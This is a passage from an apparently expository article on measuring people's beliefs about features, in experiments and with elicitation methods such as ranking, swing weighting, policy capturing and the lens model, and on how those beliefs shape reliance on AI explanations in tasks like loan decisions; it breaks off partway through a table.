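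Simple arithmetic makes this less surprising. If 80% of people hold each of three beliefs, and the beliefs are independent, only 51% hold all three. For a loan application with eleven features, people would have to be right about the direction of each feature's effect. If 80% were right about each one, again independently, only 9% would be right about all eleven.

For the other 66 participants, the labels in the table are partly wrong. Someone who thinks age matters more than education would see the highlight in case G as a match on relevance. If the researchers had skipped the questions and averaged over all participants, they would have mixed matches with clashes, and an effect of 7 points could easily have disappeared.

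The remaining 106 participants saw the same cases with the features renamed "feature A" and "feature B" and given values such as 0.85 and 0.13. This was meant to take their beliefs away. According to the paper's text, they agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the 136 who saw the real names. But a table in the appendix puts the anonymised group's agreement between 39% and 49% on each of the eight cases, an average of about 45%. If the table were right, the result would reverse, and the anonymised group would have agreed with the AI less often.

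The conflict is probably an error in the appendix. Each of the 106 people answered one case of each type, so every percentage in that column should correspond to a whole number of people, but none does. The first, 40.75%, would be 43.2 people. The percentages in the text do give whole numbers: 70.64% is 599 of 848 decisions, and 54.32% is 591 of 1,088. Chen, Feng and colleagues also kept the 70.64% in a later version of the paper. Only they could confirm the error from the raw data.

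Even if the 70.64% figure is correct, it doesn't establish over-reliance, as Chen, Feng and colleagues call it, because without correct answers nobody can tell whether the participants should have followed the AI. The alien in their own theoretical argument would do best to follow it every time. The 54.32% is close to the 50% expected from the design alone, since someone who held the assumed beliefs and ignored the AI would still agree with it in four cases out of eight. Only the group with real names answered questions about their beliefs first, which may have made them readier to use those beliefs.

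### Explanations that never make sense

Participants in the income experiment saw both matching and clashing highlights. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed each person at most one kind, to test how seeing only clashing highlights affects people's opinion of an AI. Sixty students reviewed 40 photos of cats and dogs, each labelled by a simulated classifier. Some saw red boxes over eyes, ears, snouts and paws, others saw boxes over the background or a nondescript patch of fur, and the rest saw no explanation. The classifier was right 95% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the other half.

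This was an emulation task, since anyone can tell a cat from a dog. The researchers measured how accurate students thought the classifier was, not whether the boxes improved decisions. Students predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new photos right, and then estimated its overall accuracy. On both measures, students who had seen the meaningless boxes rated the classifier lower than students who had seen no boxes, although both groups had watched it make the same number of mistakes. Students who had seen the meaningful boxes did not rate it higher than students who had seen no boxes.

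In this task, clashes lowered trust and matches did not raise it, although with about ten students in each of the six conditions, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The distrust was also no help in catching errors, because the boxes were equally meaningless for right and wrong labels.

Before their experiment, Nourani and colleagues in effect measured a relevance belief for every picture, a precaution that designers could copy. They asked 14 people to rate how well each set of boxes distinguished the animal, and they revised or dropped any explanation if fewer than 80% of its ratings fitted the intended category.

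### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Renaming features is an artificial way to remove people's beliefs. Another way is to choose a task that few people know anything about. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years with predicting what kind of forest covers an area. Most people have some opinion about what leads to reoffending, but few have one about how soil or altitude affects the mix of trees.

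Wang and Yin tested four common types of explanation, including feature importance and similar examples, against three goals: helping people understand the model, recognise when it is uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. The effects differed greatly between tasks, and in the forest cover task many explanations met none of the goals.

This fits the idea that explanations work by activating beliefs people already have. But the defendant and forest tasks differ in many ways besides familiarity, and Wang and Yin's comparison does not show which beliefs helped with the defendants. Designers can easily start by checking how familiar the intended users are with a task. If those users know as little about it as most people know about forest cover, there is little reason to expect a list of features to help much.

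### Three routes to overruling the AI

Constructed cases can only test beliefs the researcher has thought of. To find others, Chen, Liao and colleagues had their 26 participants think aloud. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, this time from nine features of real census records, such as occupation and weekly working hours. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

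Everyone decided 16 cases alone and later decided them again with the AI. For eight of these, they saw signed feature weights from LIME. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

The researchers sorted the remarks into three types of intuition, and each type gave people a route to overruling the AI.

The first type is intuition about the outcome, which is the person's own answer. One participant believed that truck drivers who haul private goods earn good money, and ignored a contrary prediction. People with a strong intuition paid little attention to the explanation, while those with a weak one searched it for faults. The second group usually followed the AI if they found no faults or couldn't understand the explanation.

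Intuition about features is the type that a list of features is supposed to activate. Participants did use relevance and mechanism beliefs, but they also reasoned in ways that separate beliefs about separate features do not capture:

- They combined features. One participant thought that the difference between an associate's and a bachelor's degree can matter more at some ages than at others.
- They inferred new ones. Several worked out a person's career stage from age, education and occupation, and then objected that the AI had given age too little weight.
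- They filled in details. On seeing "engineer", some imagined a particular kind of engineer and judged the weight accordingly.

The third type is intuition about the AI's limitations. Some participants, mainly those with machine-learning experience, doubted that the model could take context into account or handle unusual cases. Others became suspicious when they saw that the AI had been wrong about a similar person.

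Any of these routes can lead to a wrong decision. In six decisions with feature weights, a participant who had been right when deciding alone overruled an AI that was also right, mostly because they objected to some detail, such as the exact weight of one feature. This never happened with examples. The researchers suspect that people sense which features matter more but cannot say by how much, so showing exact weights leads to trivial objections.

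Feature weights also seemed to make people rely less on their own judgment. One participant described scanning the coloured words in a biography instead of reading it. When participants had answered correctly on their own and the AI was wrong, they kept the correct answer in 13 of 31 decisions with feature weights and in 24 of 38 with examples.

### Why the examples did better

| | Person alone | With feature weights | With examples | AI alone |
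|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

Income is a yes-or-no decision, so participants improve on the AI only if more than half of their rejections of its predictions are correct. For each type of explanation, the paper reports 104 income decisions, of which the AI got 65 right. With feature weights, participants rejected 7 wrong predictions and 9 right ones, so 44% of their rejections were correct and they made 65 + 7 − 9 = 63 correct decisions. With examples, they rejected 15 wrong predictions and 6 right ones, so 71% of their rejections were correct and they made 74 correct decisions.

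The examples probably helped mainly because they came with true answers. In 23 decisions across the two tasks, participants could see that the AI had been wrong about both of the similar cases. The AI was also wrong about the current case in all 23, and participants got 20 of them right. In the other decisions where the AI was wrong, participants were right only slightly more often with examples (about 25% of the time) than with feature weights (about 21%).

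LIME's weights give no such warning, whereas even a person with few beliefs can use the true answers. The five participants who did worst on their own improved from 43.8% accuracy to 52.5% with examples. Chen, Liao and colleagues suggest this also explains why Wang and Yin, who showed only examples that the AI had got right, found examples less helpful than feature weights.

The feature weights did contain a weaker sign that the AI might be wrong. When the weights for and against a prediction nearly cancelled out, the AI was wrong in 41 of 64 decisions. When they clearly favored one side, it was wrong in 37 of 144. Few participants mentioned this pattern, and participants got only 9 of the 41 right. A confidence score would probably have made the risk of error clearer.

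These findings rest on only 13 people per task. The gain from examples over no AI was marginal for income (p = .07) and modest for biographies (p = .04). Everyone worked alone first and saw the same cases again later, so practice could explain some of the gain. The participants were mostly highly educated and familiar with machine learning, and having to speak may have made them think harder than usual. Chen, Liao and colleagues ask readers to treat the numbers as exploratory.

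The advantage over the AI also depends on which cases the researchers chose. They deliberately included six errors among the 16 predictions. On the full test sets, the income model was right 80.8% of the time and the biography model 75.4%. At those rates, if participants had responded to right and wrong predictions in the same way as they did in the study, they would have scored about 80.7% and 75.8% with examples, about the same as the AI alone.

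The remarks are more useful than the scores because they show what kinds of beliefs people bring to such decisions. Asking people which explanation they prefer would have been less informative, because seven of the eleven participants who preferred the feature weights did better with examples.

A person whose own answers match the AI's has little basis for overruling it. Participants who agreed with the AI more often when working alone tended to be less accurate with feature weights (correlations of −0.34 for income and −0.41 for biographies), but 13 people are too few to establish a correlation of that size.

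### Learning where the AI goes wrong

Beliefs about the AI's limitations differ from the others because a person can use them without knowing anything about the task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied these beliefs in isolation with a game. An AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, and the players, recruited online, could not tell for themselves. If they accepted Marvin's answer, they won 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead press a button to get the correct answer, with no gain or loss. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

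Marvin's mistakes followed a rule, such as failing on small circles, which players had to work out from the result of each round. One player first decided that small red circles were the problem and then lost money on small blue ones. This player took about 45 rounds to start consistently avoiding small circles of any colour.

Players generally improved with practice, but some rules were much harder to learn than others. Scores were lower when Marvin failed on two unrelated combinations, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also fell as the objects gained more features. Randomness in Marvin's failures lowered scores the most. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and on 15% of the others, players barely improved, and only about half of them made the best choice even late in the game. If anything, these results overstate how well players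 learned, because they exclude the lowest-scoring quarter of players.

Real models are more like the random version. A loan model has many features, and its errors rarely follow a rule as simple as "small circles". Feedback is also slow, since a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Loan officers will still form beliefs about where the AI fails, but a designer should expect many of them to be wrong.

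Such beliefs are also specific to one version of the model. Bansal and colleagues found that an update that introduces errors on cases where users have learned to trust the AI can make the person and the AI perform worse together, even when the new model is more accurate. In later work, they advise developers to avoid such updates.

### Features that people think should not count

Some participants who thought aloud discounted predictions that gave gender a large weight. Others discounted predictions when the AI had made different ones for similar people of different genders. Such beliefs, like a judge's objection to the use of race, can be about fairness, facts, or both. Designers therefore need to ask separately whether people think a feature predicts the outcome and whether they think it should affect the decision.

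*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) distinguishes protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, from proxy features, which stand in for them. For example, if a loan model leaves out ethnicity, it may still use the applicant's postcode. Most loan officers would be alarmed by an explanation that highlighted ethnicity, but a highlighted postcode would alarm only those who know that it partly reveals ethnicity and think of this at the time. An officer who strongly objects to discrimination but lacks that knowledge would see nothing wrong with the explanation.

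### A checklist of beliefs to measure

The table below lists the beliefs to measure for a given task, with examples from loan decisions. For each belief, the designer also needs to know how many of the intended users hold it, since the income experiment lost almost half of its participants to wrong assumptions. The designer should then check in past cases whether predictions that conflict with the belief are wrong more often than others.

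| What to measure | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own answer, and how sure they are | "She will repay, I'm fairly certain" | People tend to reject predictions that contradict a confident answer, whatever the explanation |
| Which features matter more, as a rough order | Income matters more than time at the current address | People can rank features more easily than they can judge exact weights |
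| The direction of each effect, allowing "none" and "don't know" | More existing debt makes default more likely | Without this belief, a person cannot tell whether a signed bar points the wrong way |
| Features whose effect depends on another | A large loan is risky only if income is low | People reason about combinations, but a list shows one feature at a time |
| Facts that people infer from the features | Age and job title suggest a career stage | Two people can read the same feature differently |
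| Features that should not count, and their proxies | Ethnicity, and the postcode that partly reveals it | People may overrule a prediction for the sake of fairness even when it is accurate |
| Where the AI tends to go wrong | It does badly with self-employed applicants | People can use this without knowing the task, but it may be out of date after an update |

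## Asking people what they believe about features

Asking loan officers directly is the quickest way to find out what they believe about borrowers. In the income experiment, Chen, Feng and colleagues asked only four questions. Participants said whether education, and then age, had a positive, negative or no correlation with income. They then picked which of the two was more indicative of income and rated their confidence in that choice on a five-point agreement scale.

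The questions took little time (the median participant finished the whole study in 3.32 minutes), but they miss a good deal that a designer needs to know:

- Someone who thinks education matters slightly more than age gives the same answers as someone who thinks it matters ten times as much.
- Many people believe that income rises with age until retirement and then falls, and none of the three options fits that belief. The task description limited ages to between 20 and 50, but the positive option mentioned only "older people", which may have brought pensioners to mind.
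- A participant may think that a master's degree pays off only after some years of work. Two features form only one such combination, but eleven features form 55 pairs.
- There was no "don't know" option, so people without an opinion had to guess or choose "not correlated", which is itself a belief.

### Preparing the questions

The right people to ask are the AI's intended users, or others with the same training and experience. How many to ask depends on the precision needed. With the 136 people who answered in the income experiment, the share holding the assumed beliefs has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With 30 people, the margin would be about 18 points. A bank with only 30 loan officers can ask all of them.

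Researchers have to ask people what they believe about features before showing them any AI output. Karduni, Markant and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement*, had 212 people record their beliefs about pairs of variables, look at a scatterplot of each pair, and record their beliefs again. The second answers moved strongly towards the correlations in the plots. *When do data visualizations persuade?* (2023) raises the possibility that people in such experiments don't change their minds and simply reproduce the correlation they have just seen. Someone who has seen a model's feature bars could do the same. Making a decision can also distort the answers, because people tend to rate the attributes that favour the option they are choosing more highly.

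It is best to ask an open question, such as "What would you look at to judge whether this applicant will repay?", before showing any list. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants' free comments on explanations mentioned features 205 times, covering 34 types. For loan approval, they mentioned employment and annual income 17 times each. Some features that people name will be missing from the model, and a loan officer who relies on one of them may have information that the model lacks.

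The structured questions then cover every feature that the display will show, in random order and using the display's wording. Each question needs to state the feature's range, because age may matter a great deal among applicants from 18 to 80 and hardly at all among applicants from 30 to 35. Swing weighting, a method from decision analysis, includes these ranges. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* describes how people see each attribute's worst and best levels, rank these "swings" by how much the improvement matters, and give each swing points. The method was designed to measure preferences, but a designer can easily adapt it to measure beliefs by asking how much each swing changes the chance of repayment.

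Participants should report their confidence separately for each belief. A five-point scale is enough for a belief about direction. For a belief about quantity, *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data* (2020) had participants type their best estimate as a percentage and then drag the ends of a range to show how unsure they were. The instructions told them to stretch the range from 0 to 100% if their estimate was a pure guess, and a sentence above the slider stated the range in words.

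However, confidence is a poor measure of knowledge. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found, in a logical reasoning experiment with 249 participants, that people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. A designer with past cases can check whether officers' confident beliefs are correct more often than their other beliefs. If they aren't, confidence may still predict which officers will overrule the AI, but it is no evidence that they will be right.

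### Choosing a format

| Format | What it yields | Cost for eleven features | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | An order | One task | Forces a difference between features that seem equal |
| Best–worst choices from short lists | An order with rough distances | About a dozen choices | Shows only relative importance |
| Paired comparison | An order with strengths | 55 comparisons | Tired people contradict themselves |
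| Dividing 100 points | Shares that add up | One task, with arithmetic | Raising one feature forces others down |
| Rating each feature from 0 to 100 | Relative sizes | 11 ratings | Ratings bunch near the top |
| Slider for a marginal effect | Direction and size, in units of the outcome | 11 sliders, more for curves and combinations | Demands a precision that people may lack |
| Drawing a correlation | Direction, strength and uncertainty | Practice, then two steps per feature | Assumes a straight line |
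| Open question | Features and reasons in people's own words | Quick to ask, slow to code | Misses whatever does not come to mind |
| Formal expert protocol | A probability distribution | A facilitator and often several rounds | Agreement can hide individual beliefs |

People weight features less consistently when they divide 100 points among them than when they rate each one directly, although dividing points seems a closer match to a list of feature contributions. In *Testing the reliability of weight elicitation methods*, Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000) had people weight attributes twice and applied both sets of weights to simulated choices. The two sets led to the same choice 88% of the time with direct ratings and 74% of the time with divided points. In *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2001), agreement was 91% when people gave the most important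 attribute 100 and rated the others against it, 87% with ordinary ratings, and 75% when they started from the least important attribute.

Those figures measure consistency. *Comparing the validity of numerical judgements* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2013) tested accuracy with a task that has known answers, judging the lengths of lines in bar charts. Individuals were more accurate when they gave ratings than when they divided up points, but the difference disappeared in group averages. A designer who needs shares can therefore collect ratings and convert them. If someone rates education 100, age 50, hours 30 and occupation 20, the ratings total 200, so the shares are 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%.

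Stated weights also tend to be too similar to one another. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, patients with diabetes weighted the attributes of glucose monitors, and every attribute received between 12% and 17% of the total. The largest weight was 1.4 times the smallest, compared with 14.9 times when the weights were estimated from choices (the subject of the next section).

Ratings can bunch in the same way. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a survey in which 1,396 people rated the importance of seven qualities in AI responses from 0 to 100. Four of the seven averaged above 80. To recover each person's priorities, they subtracted the person's average from each of their ratings and divided the result by the spread of those ratings. They had to leave out 33 people who gave all seven qualities the same rating.

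Paired comparison spread the weights out more than best–worst choices in one study. In *Does technique matter*, Van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014) tested five formats on 60 students, who weighted 14 criteria for funding medical treatments. The gap between a student's largest and smallest weights averaged 0.156 with paired comparison and 0.076 with best–worst choices. The researchers prefer paired comparison for this reason, but the wider spread could exaggerate differences in how important the criteria are to students, and only 15 students used each of these two formats. Comparing every pair of 14 criteria takes 91 judgements, so the researchers grouped the criteria to reduce this number.

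Unlike these formats, a slider for a marginal effect gives a direction, as well as a size that the designer can compare with the model. The designer might ask how many more borrowers in 100 would default if their existing debt doubled and everything else stayed the same. A study discussed later used sliders with property experts. The designer can detect a curve by repeating the question at low, middle and high levels of debt, and a combination by asking it once for low incomes and once for high ones. Asking about all 55 pairs would exhaust participants, so it makes sense to ask only about combinations that people mentioned in their open answers.

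### Drawing a correlation

Some people find it easier to draw a relationship than to put a number on it. In the "Line + Cone" method of Karduni and colleagues, a person tilts a line to show the correlation they think is most likely between two variables, from −1 to +1. They then widen or narrow a cone of grey lines around it until the cone covers every other correlation they find plausible.

The researchers tested the drawing method against a slower one, in which people chose between two lines 100 times for each pair of variables, and the chosen line went forward to the next round. Of 152 recruits, 92 passed the checks for attention and sensible answers. The two methods agreed only modestly. For four of the five pairs, the correlations between the two sets of best estimates ranged from 0.26 to 0.45. For height and income, the correlation was 0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable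 from zero. Agreement on uncertainty ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. Karduni and colleagues consider this good enough to validate the drawing method. It probably is for comparing groups, but it is weak support for decisions about an individual officer. Some of the noise may come from the slower method.

*Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar tool that also shows people what their belief implies. As they adjust the line and an uncertainty slider, the screen shows a new set of sample points five times a second. In *PriorWeaver* (2025), people express their beliefs by building an example dataset, which could in principle capture combinations of features that a single line cannot.

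The correlation a person draws is also different from a marginal effect, which holds the other features fixed. A loan officer may have noticed that people with large loans default less often, because banks give large loans mainly to people with high incomes, but may also believe that a larger loan is riskier at any given income. The officer would then sincerely draw a downward line for loan size and default but move the slider upwards. The designer therefore has to say whether the other features stay fixed.

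### Formal protocols for experts

Analysts who need expert estimates of uncertain quantities often use a formal protocol. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes five for health care. In all five, experts first answer individually, usually by giving a probability distribution instead of a single number. The protocols differ mainly in the steps after that.

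In the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), a facilitator leads a discussion of the individual answers until the group agrees on a distribution. If agreement doesn't come naturally, the experts consider how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. In a modified Delphi process, the experts see anonymous answers and reasons from the first round but never talk to each other. They then revise their own answers, and the analyst averages the results. In the IDEA protocol, experts answer individually, discuss their answers, and then answer individually again. The Medical Research Council's protocol normally skips the discussion and gives every expert equal weight. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

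These protocols take a lot of resources to run. SHELF's developers, Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, provide free-standing documents, templates and software that they think an untrained facilitator could follow, but Soares and colleagues say the role calls for training and experience.

More importantly, the protocols are designed to produce the best estimate of the truth, whereas the designer of an explanation needs to know what each officer believes, including the mistakes. An officer who is wrong about self-employed applicants will reject good predictions about them, and could continue to do so even after a consensus meeting has corrected the recorded answer. The individual answers from the first round are therefore the most useful to the designer. The group's estimate can still serve as a provisional standard of correctness where there are no past cases to check against. Cooke's test questions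 are also worth borrowing, since a bank can easily write some from loans whose outcomes it already knows.

### Comparing stated beliefs with the model

Once people state their beliefs, the designer can compare them with what the model does. The numbers in this example are invented. The person's shares are the converted ratings from above, and the model's shares are each feature's average absolute contribution over many cases.

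| | Education | Age | Hours | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's share, $p_i$ | 50 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Model's share, $m_i$ | 20 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Smaller of the two | 20 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Person's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Model's rank | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

One measure of match is the overlap, the number of points that the person and the model place on the same features:

$$\sum_i \min(p_i,m_i)=20+25+15+10=70$$

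Another is the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, and there are $n$ features, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\,(4+0+1+9)}{4\times 15}=-0.4$$

An overlap of 70 out of 100 can overstate agreement, and a rank correlation of −0.4 can overstate disagreement. Someone with no opinion who gave every feature 25 points would have an overlap of 85, higher than this person's. Flat answers can therefore raise the overlap, and stated weights are often too flat already. The rank correlation ignores how large the differences are, and it is very coarse with only four features. Of the 24 possible orders, 9 would give −0.4 or lower, so a person who ranked the features at random would score this low more than a third of the time.

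The better measure depends on what the person will see and decide. If the display highlights only the top feature, this person expects education but sees occupation, so the explanation contradicts what they expect regardless of the overlap score. If the display lists all four features with their sizes, the gap for each feature is more informative than any single score. Occupation has 30 points more than this person expects and education has 30 fewer, so they are most likely to question those two bars.

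General beliefs about features do not translate directly into expectations about a single case. SHAP measures contributions against an average, so an applicant with a typical level of education may get a SHAP value close to zero for education even if the model relies heavily on it. This doesn't contradict a belief that education matters. The expected sign also depends on the case. A belief that income rises with education matches a positive SHAP value for someone with a master's degree and a negative one for someone who left school after middle school. To score whether the sign matches the belief, the designer has to take the person's level of education into account.

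### Answers that change on retest

A designer should ask some people the same questions twice to see how consistent their answers are. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026), about 100 people ranked ten life values twice within a few minutes. Another 100 made best–worst choices twice, picking the most and least important values from 11 short lists. Agreement between the two attempts, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones), averaged 0.47 for ranking and 0.69 for best–worst choices. Of the people who ranked the values, 54% put a different one first the second time, and the middle of the list was even less stable.

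A third of the participants saw different labels the second time, which lowered those averages. With the same labels, agreement was 0.55 for ranking and 0.82 for best–worst choices. A tau of 0.55 means that about 10 of the 45 pairs of values swapped order. Best–worst choices were more reliable but took longer, 8.6 minutes for the experiment compared with 4.6 for ranking. Life values are supposed to be stable over years, so most of this change is probably measurement error. Beliefs about what predicts default may be more or less stable than life values. The studies of weighting formats mostly concern preferences, so they do not settle this.

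The retest also gives a realistic limit on how closely an officer's shares can match the model's. If an officer's two sets of shares overlap by only 75 points, an overlap of 70 with the model is about as high as anyone could expect.

### Averages that hide disagreement

Errors and differences between people partly cancel out in averages. In the experiment by van Til and colleagues, each student weighted the criteria on a five-point scale and again in another format. The group's average weights agreed well across formats, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.97. Within individual students, correlations averaged only 0.43 to 0.66. Average weights therefore describe a group fairly safely, but they are a poor basis for tailoring an explanation to one person.

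Even for a group, the average can describe a belief that nobody holds. If half of the officers think self-employment makes default much more likely and half think it makes default much less likely, the average effect is zero. Karduni and colleagues found that people's beliefs about income tax and poverty rates were spread almost evenly from −1 to +1, while for the other variable pairs they plotted, most people's beliefs clustered around a common answer. In *What matters most to patients with multiple myeloma?*, every treatment attribute ranked first for at least one patient and last for another.

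A designer can avoid the problem by reporting how many people chose each direction and plotting all the answers for any quantity. If two large groups disagree, the same explanation will match one group's beliefs and conflict with the other's.

### Different readings of the same question

Two people can give different answers because they understand a feature differently. When Liang and colleagues replaced a label such as "benevolence" with "helpful, honest, forgiving", or the reverse, agreement between the two best–worst tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.41. Researchers had previously validated the longer labels as descriptions of the same values. The label "income" on a loan application, which nobody has validated, could mean one person's salary or a whole household's earnings.

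A designer's measure of a feature may also differ from the way people think of it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that people who said a quality mattered to them gave higher ratings to responses from AI models that other people perceived as strong on that quality, but not to responses that scored well on the text measures designed to capture it. Similarly, an officer who says that "stability" matters may have no view on "months at current address", even if the data scientist treats the two as the same.

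The word "importance" also causes confusion. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants treated the sign and size of a feature's current contribution as evidence of which way to change it. When asked whether income "counts against" an applicant, one officer may answer about this applicant's low income and another about income in general. Asking a few people to explain each question in their own words before the survey starts will reveal many of these problems.

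### How asking changes later decisions

People may use their beliefs more when they have just stated them. Koonchanok and colleagues asked people to infer the true relationship behind scatterplots, some of which showed misleading samples. Those who drew the relationship they expected before seeing the data made 21% more correct inferences and about 12% fewer false discoveries than those who gave their beliefs only afterward.

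That helps anyone who wants people to think critically about a display, but it makes explanations harder to test. If every participant in an experiment states their beliefs first, they may catch more of the AI's errors than officers who are never asked about their beliefs at work. The bank could make the questions part of the normal procedure, but officers would probably start answering them mechanically after a few weeks.

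Otherwise, the designer can ask only a random subset of participants these questions and compare their decisions with everyone else's. *Bayesian-Assisted Inference* used this design, and two of its six groups gave no beliefs in advance. Because the researchers didn't know what people in those two groups believed beforehand, they had to assign them a common starting belief based on other participants' answers. That works only where people broadly agree. Where they don't, the designer can ask each person well before the experiment, hoping they will forget the questions but still hold the same beliefs.

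## Inferring beliefs from the decisions people make

Decisions can reveal beliefs that a survey misses. If a loan officer turns down applicants with large debts more often than otherwise similar applicants with small ones, the officer is treating debt as a sign of risk, whatever they say about debt when asked. To measure this with policy capturing, a researcher has one person decide many cases and then uses regression to estimate how much each feature influenced the decisions.

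### Policy capturing step by step

The researcher starts by writing cases in which each feature varies independently of the others. In a bank's real files, large loans go mostly to people with high incomes, so it is hard to tell from a regression which of the two features an officer responded to. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment* describes an experiment in which seven expert livestock judges each made 128 judgments of pigs described by 11 independent features. The same judges also rated photographs of eight pigs, twice each. Rating photographs was closer to the judges' normal work, but 16 judgments are far too few to estimate 11 weights.

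Setting each feature's value independently can produce absurd cases, such as a 22-year-old who has worked for one employer for 30 years. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, had people choose between homes and avoided extreme values so that no combination would look unreasonable.

The person then decides the cases without seeing any AI output or correct answers. Asking for a number, such as the chance of default, gives more information than asking for a yes or no, and it separates beliefs about risk from willingness to take risks. Two officers may agree on every applicant's chance of default even though one accepts only the safest.

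Next, the researcher fits a regression for each person:

$$Y_s=b_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k}b_jX_j+\varepsilon_s$$

Here $Y_s$ is the person's judgment of a case, $X_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $b_j$ is the weight of that feature, and $\varepsilon_s$ is the part of the judgment that the $k$ features do not explain. For yes-or-no decisions, logistic regression serves the same purpose. The invented results below are for an officer who estimated the chance of default in percentage points.

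| Feature | Range in the cases | Weight | Effect over the whole range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €20,000 to €70,000 | −0.6 per €1,000 | 30 points | 58% |
| Existing debt | €0 to €40,000 | +0.5 per €1,000 | 20 points | 38% |
| Years at address | 0 to 20 | −0.1 per year | 2 points | 4% |

The signs are the officer's apparent mechanism beliefs, namely that debt raises the risk and income lowers it. The shares are the apparent relevance beliefs, which the researcher can compare with stated shares or with the AI's. But the shares also depend on which cases the officer judges. If incomes had run only from €20,000 to €45,000, income would have had an effect of 15 points and ranked below debt, even though the officer's beliefs were the same. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends measuring importance by the raw weight (here −0.6 per €1,000), partly because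 it does not depend on how the features correlate.

A weight near zero is harder to interpret. The officer may consider the feature irrelevant, or may think it should not count. An officer who considers both the youngest and the oldest applicants risky could also have a weight near zero for age, because the two effects cancel out. Estimating a separate effect for each of several age bands would show this pattern. If the officer decided only a few cases, a weight that is not statistically significant is weak evidence that the feature had no effect, because the test would miss many real effects.

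The last step is to check the weights on cases the researcher did not use to estimate them. In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, 239 people chose between three hypothetical homes 14 times, and did so again with new homes a day or two later. The weights predicted about 93% of the choices used to estimate them but only about 83% of the choices from the other session, compared with 33% for random guessing.

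But good predictions do not guarantee that the weights are right. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, considers two uncorrelated features, X and Y. X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, although the first gives more weight to Y and the second to X. A researcher could therefore predict an officer's decisions quite well and still be wrong about which feature matters more to the officer. To avoid this mistake, researchers can report a margin of error for each weight and treat two features as tied when their margins overlap widely.

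### How many cases each person needs

Dawes suggests that regression weights need 15 or 20 cases per feature to predict new cases better than equal weights do. For eleven features, that means 165 to 220 cases, or roughly an hour at 20 seconds each. His figure applies to predicting outcomes such as exam grades, and the number needed depends on how predictable the outcome is. People's judgments are often fairly predictable, so fewer cases may be enough. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled five decades of similar studies, in which each person made 88 judgments on average.

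Pooling information across people can reduce the number further. Cash and Oppenheimer needed only 14 choices per person for six features because they used a hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's weights together and lets the group average inform each individual estimate. In the simplest version, if $b_i$ is the weight estimated from one person's decisions alone and $\bar b$ is the group average, the pooled estimate is

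$$\hat b_i=\lambda b_i+(1-\lambda)\bar b,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $\tau$ is how much people really differ and $\sigma$ is the error in one person's estimate. Suppose an officer's own decisions give debt a weight of 0.2, the group average is 0.6, and $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.3. Then $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the pooled estimate is 0.4. With four times as many cases, $\sigma$ would fall to 0.15, $\lambda$ would rise to 0.8, and the estimate would be 0.28, closer to the officer's own decisions.

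Pooling therefore makes unusual people look more typical than they are, which is a problem for a designer who wants to find the officers whose beliefs differ from everyone else's. Pooling works worst when a group is split into two camps. Cash and Oppenheimer's simulations suggested that it needs at least about 200 people, far more than the 30 officers a bank might have.

### The lens model

Policy capturing shows which rule a person seems to follow, but the designer also needs to know whether that rule is accurate. The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed describing the person's judgments and the correct answers as functions of the same features. In this "lens model", the researcher fits a separate regression to each. This requires past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans.

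Each regression splits its target into a part that the features predict and a remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated with the features, so the correlation between judgments and correct answers can come from only two places: the two predicted parts or the two remainders. Ledyard Tucker expressed this in an equation in 1964:

$$r=G\,R_e\,R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

| Term | Meaning | Example |
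|---|---|---|
| $r$ | Achievement: the correlation between the person's judgments and the correct answers | 0.42 |
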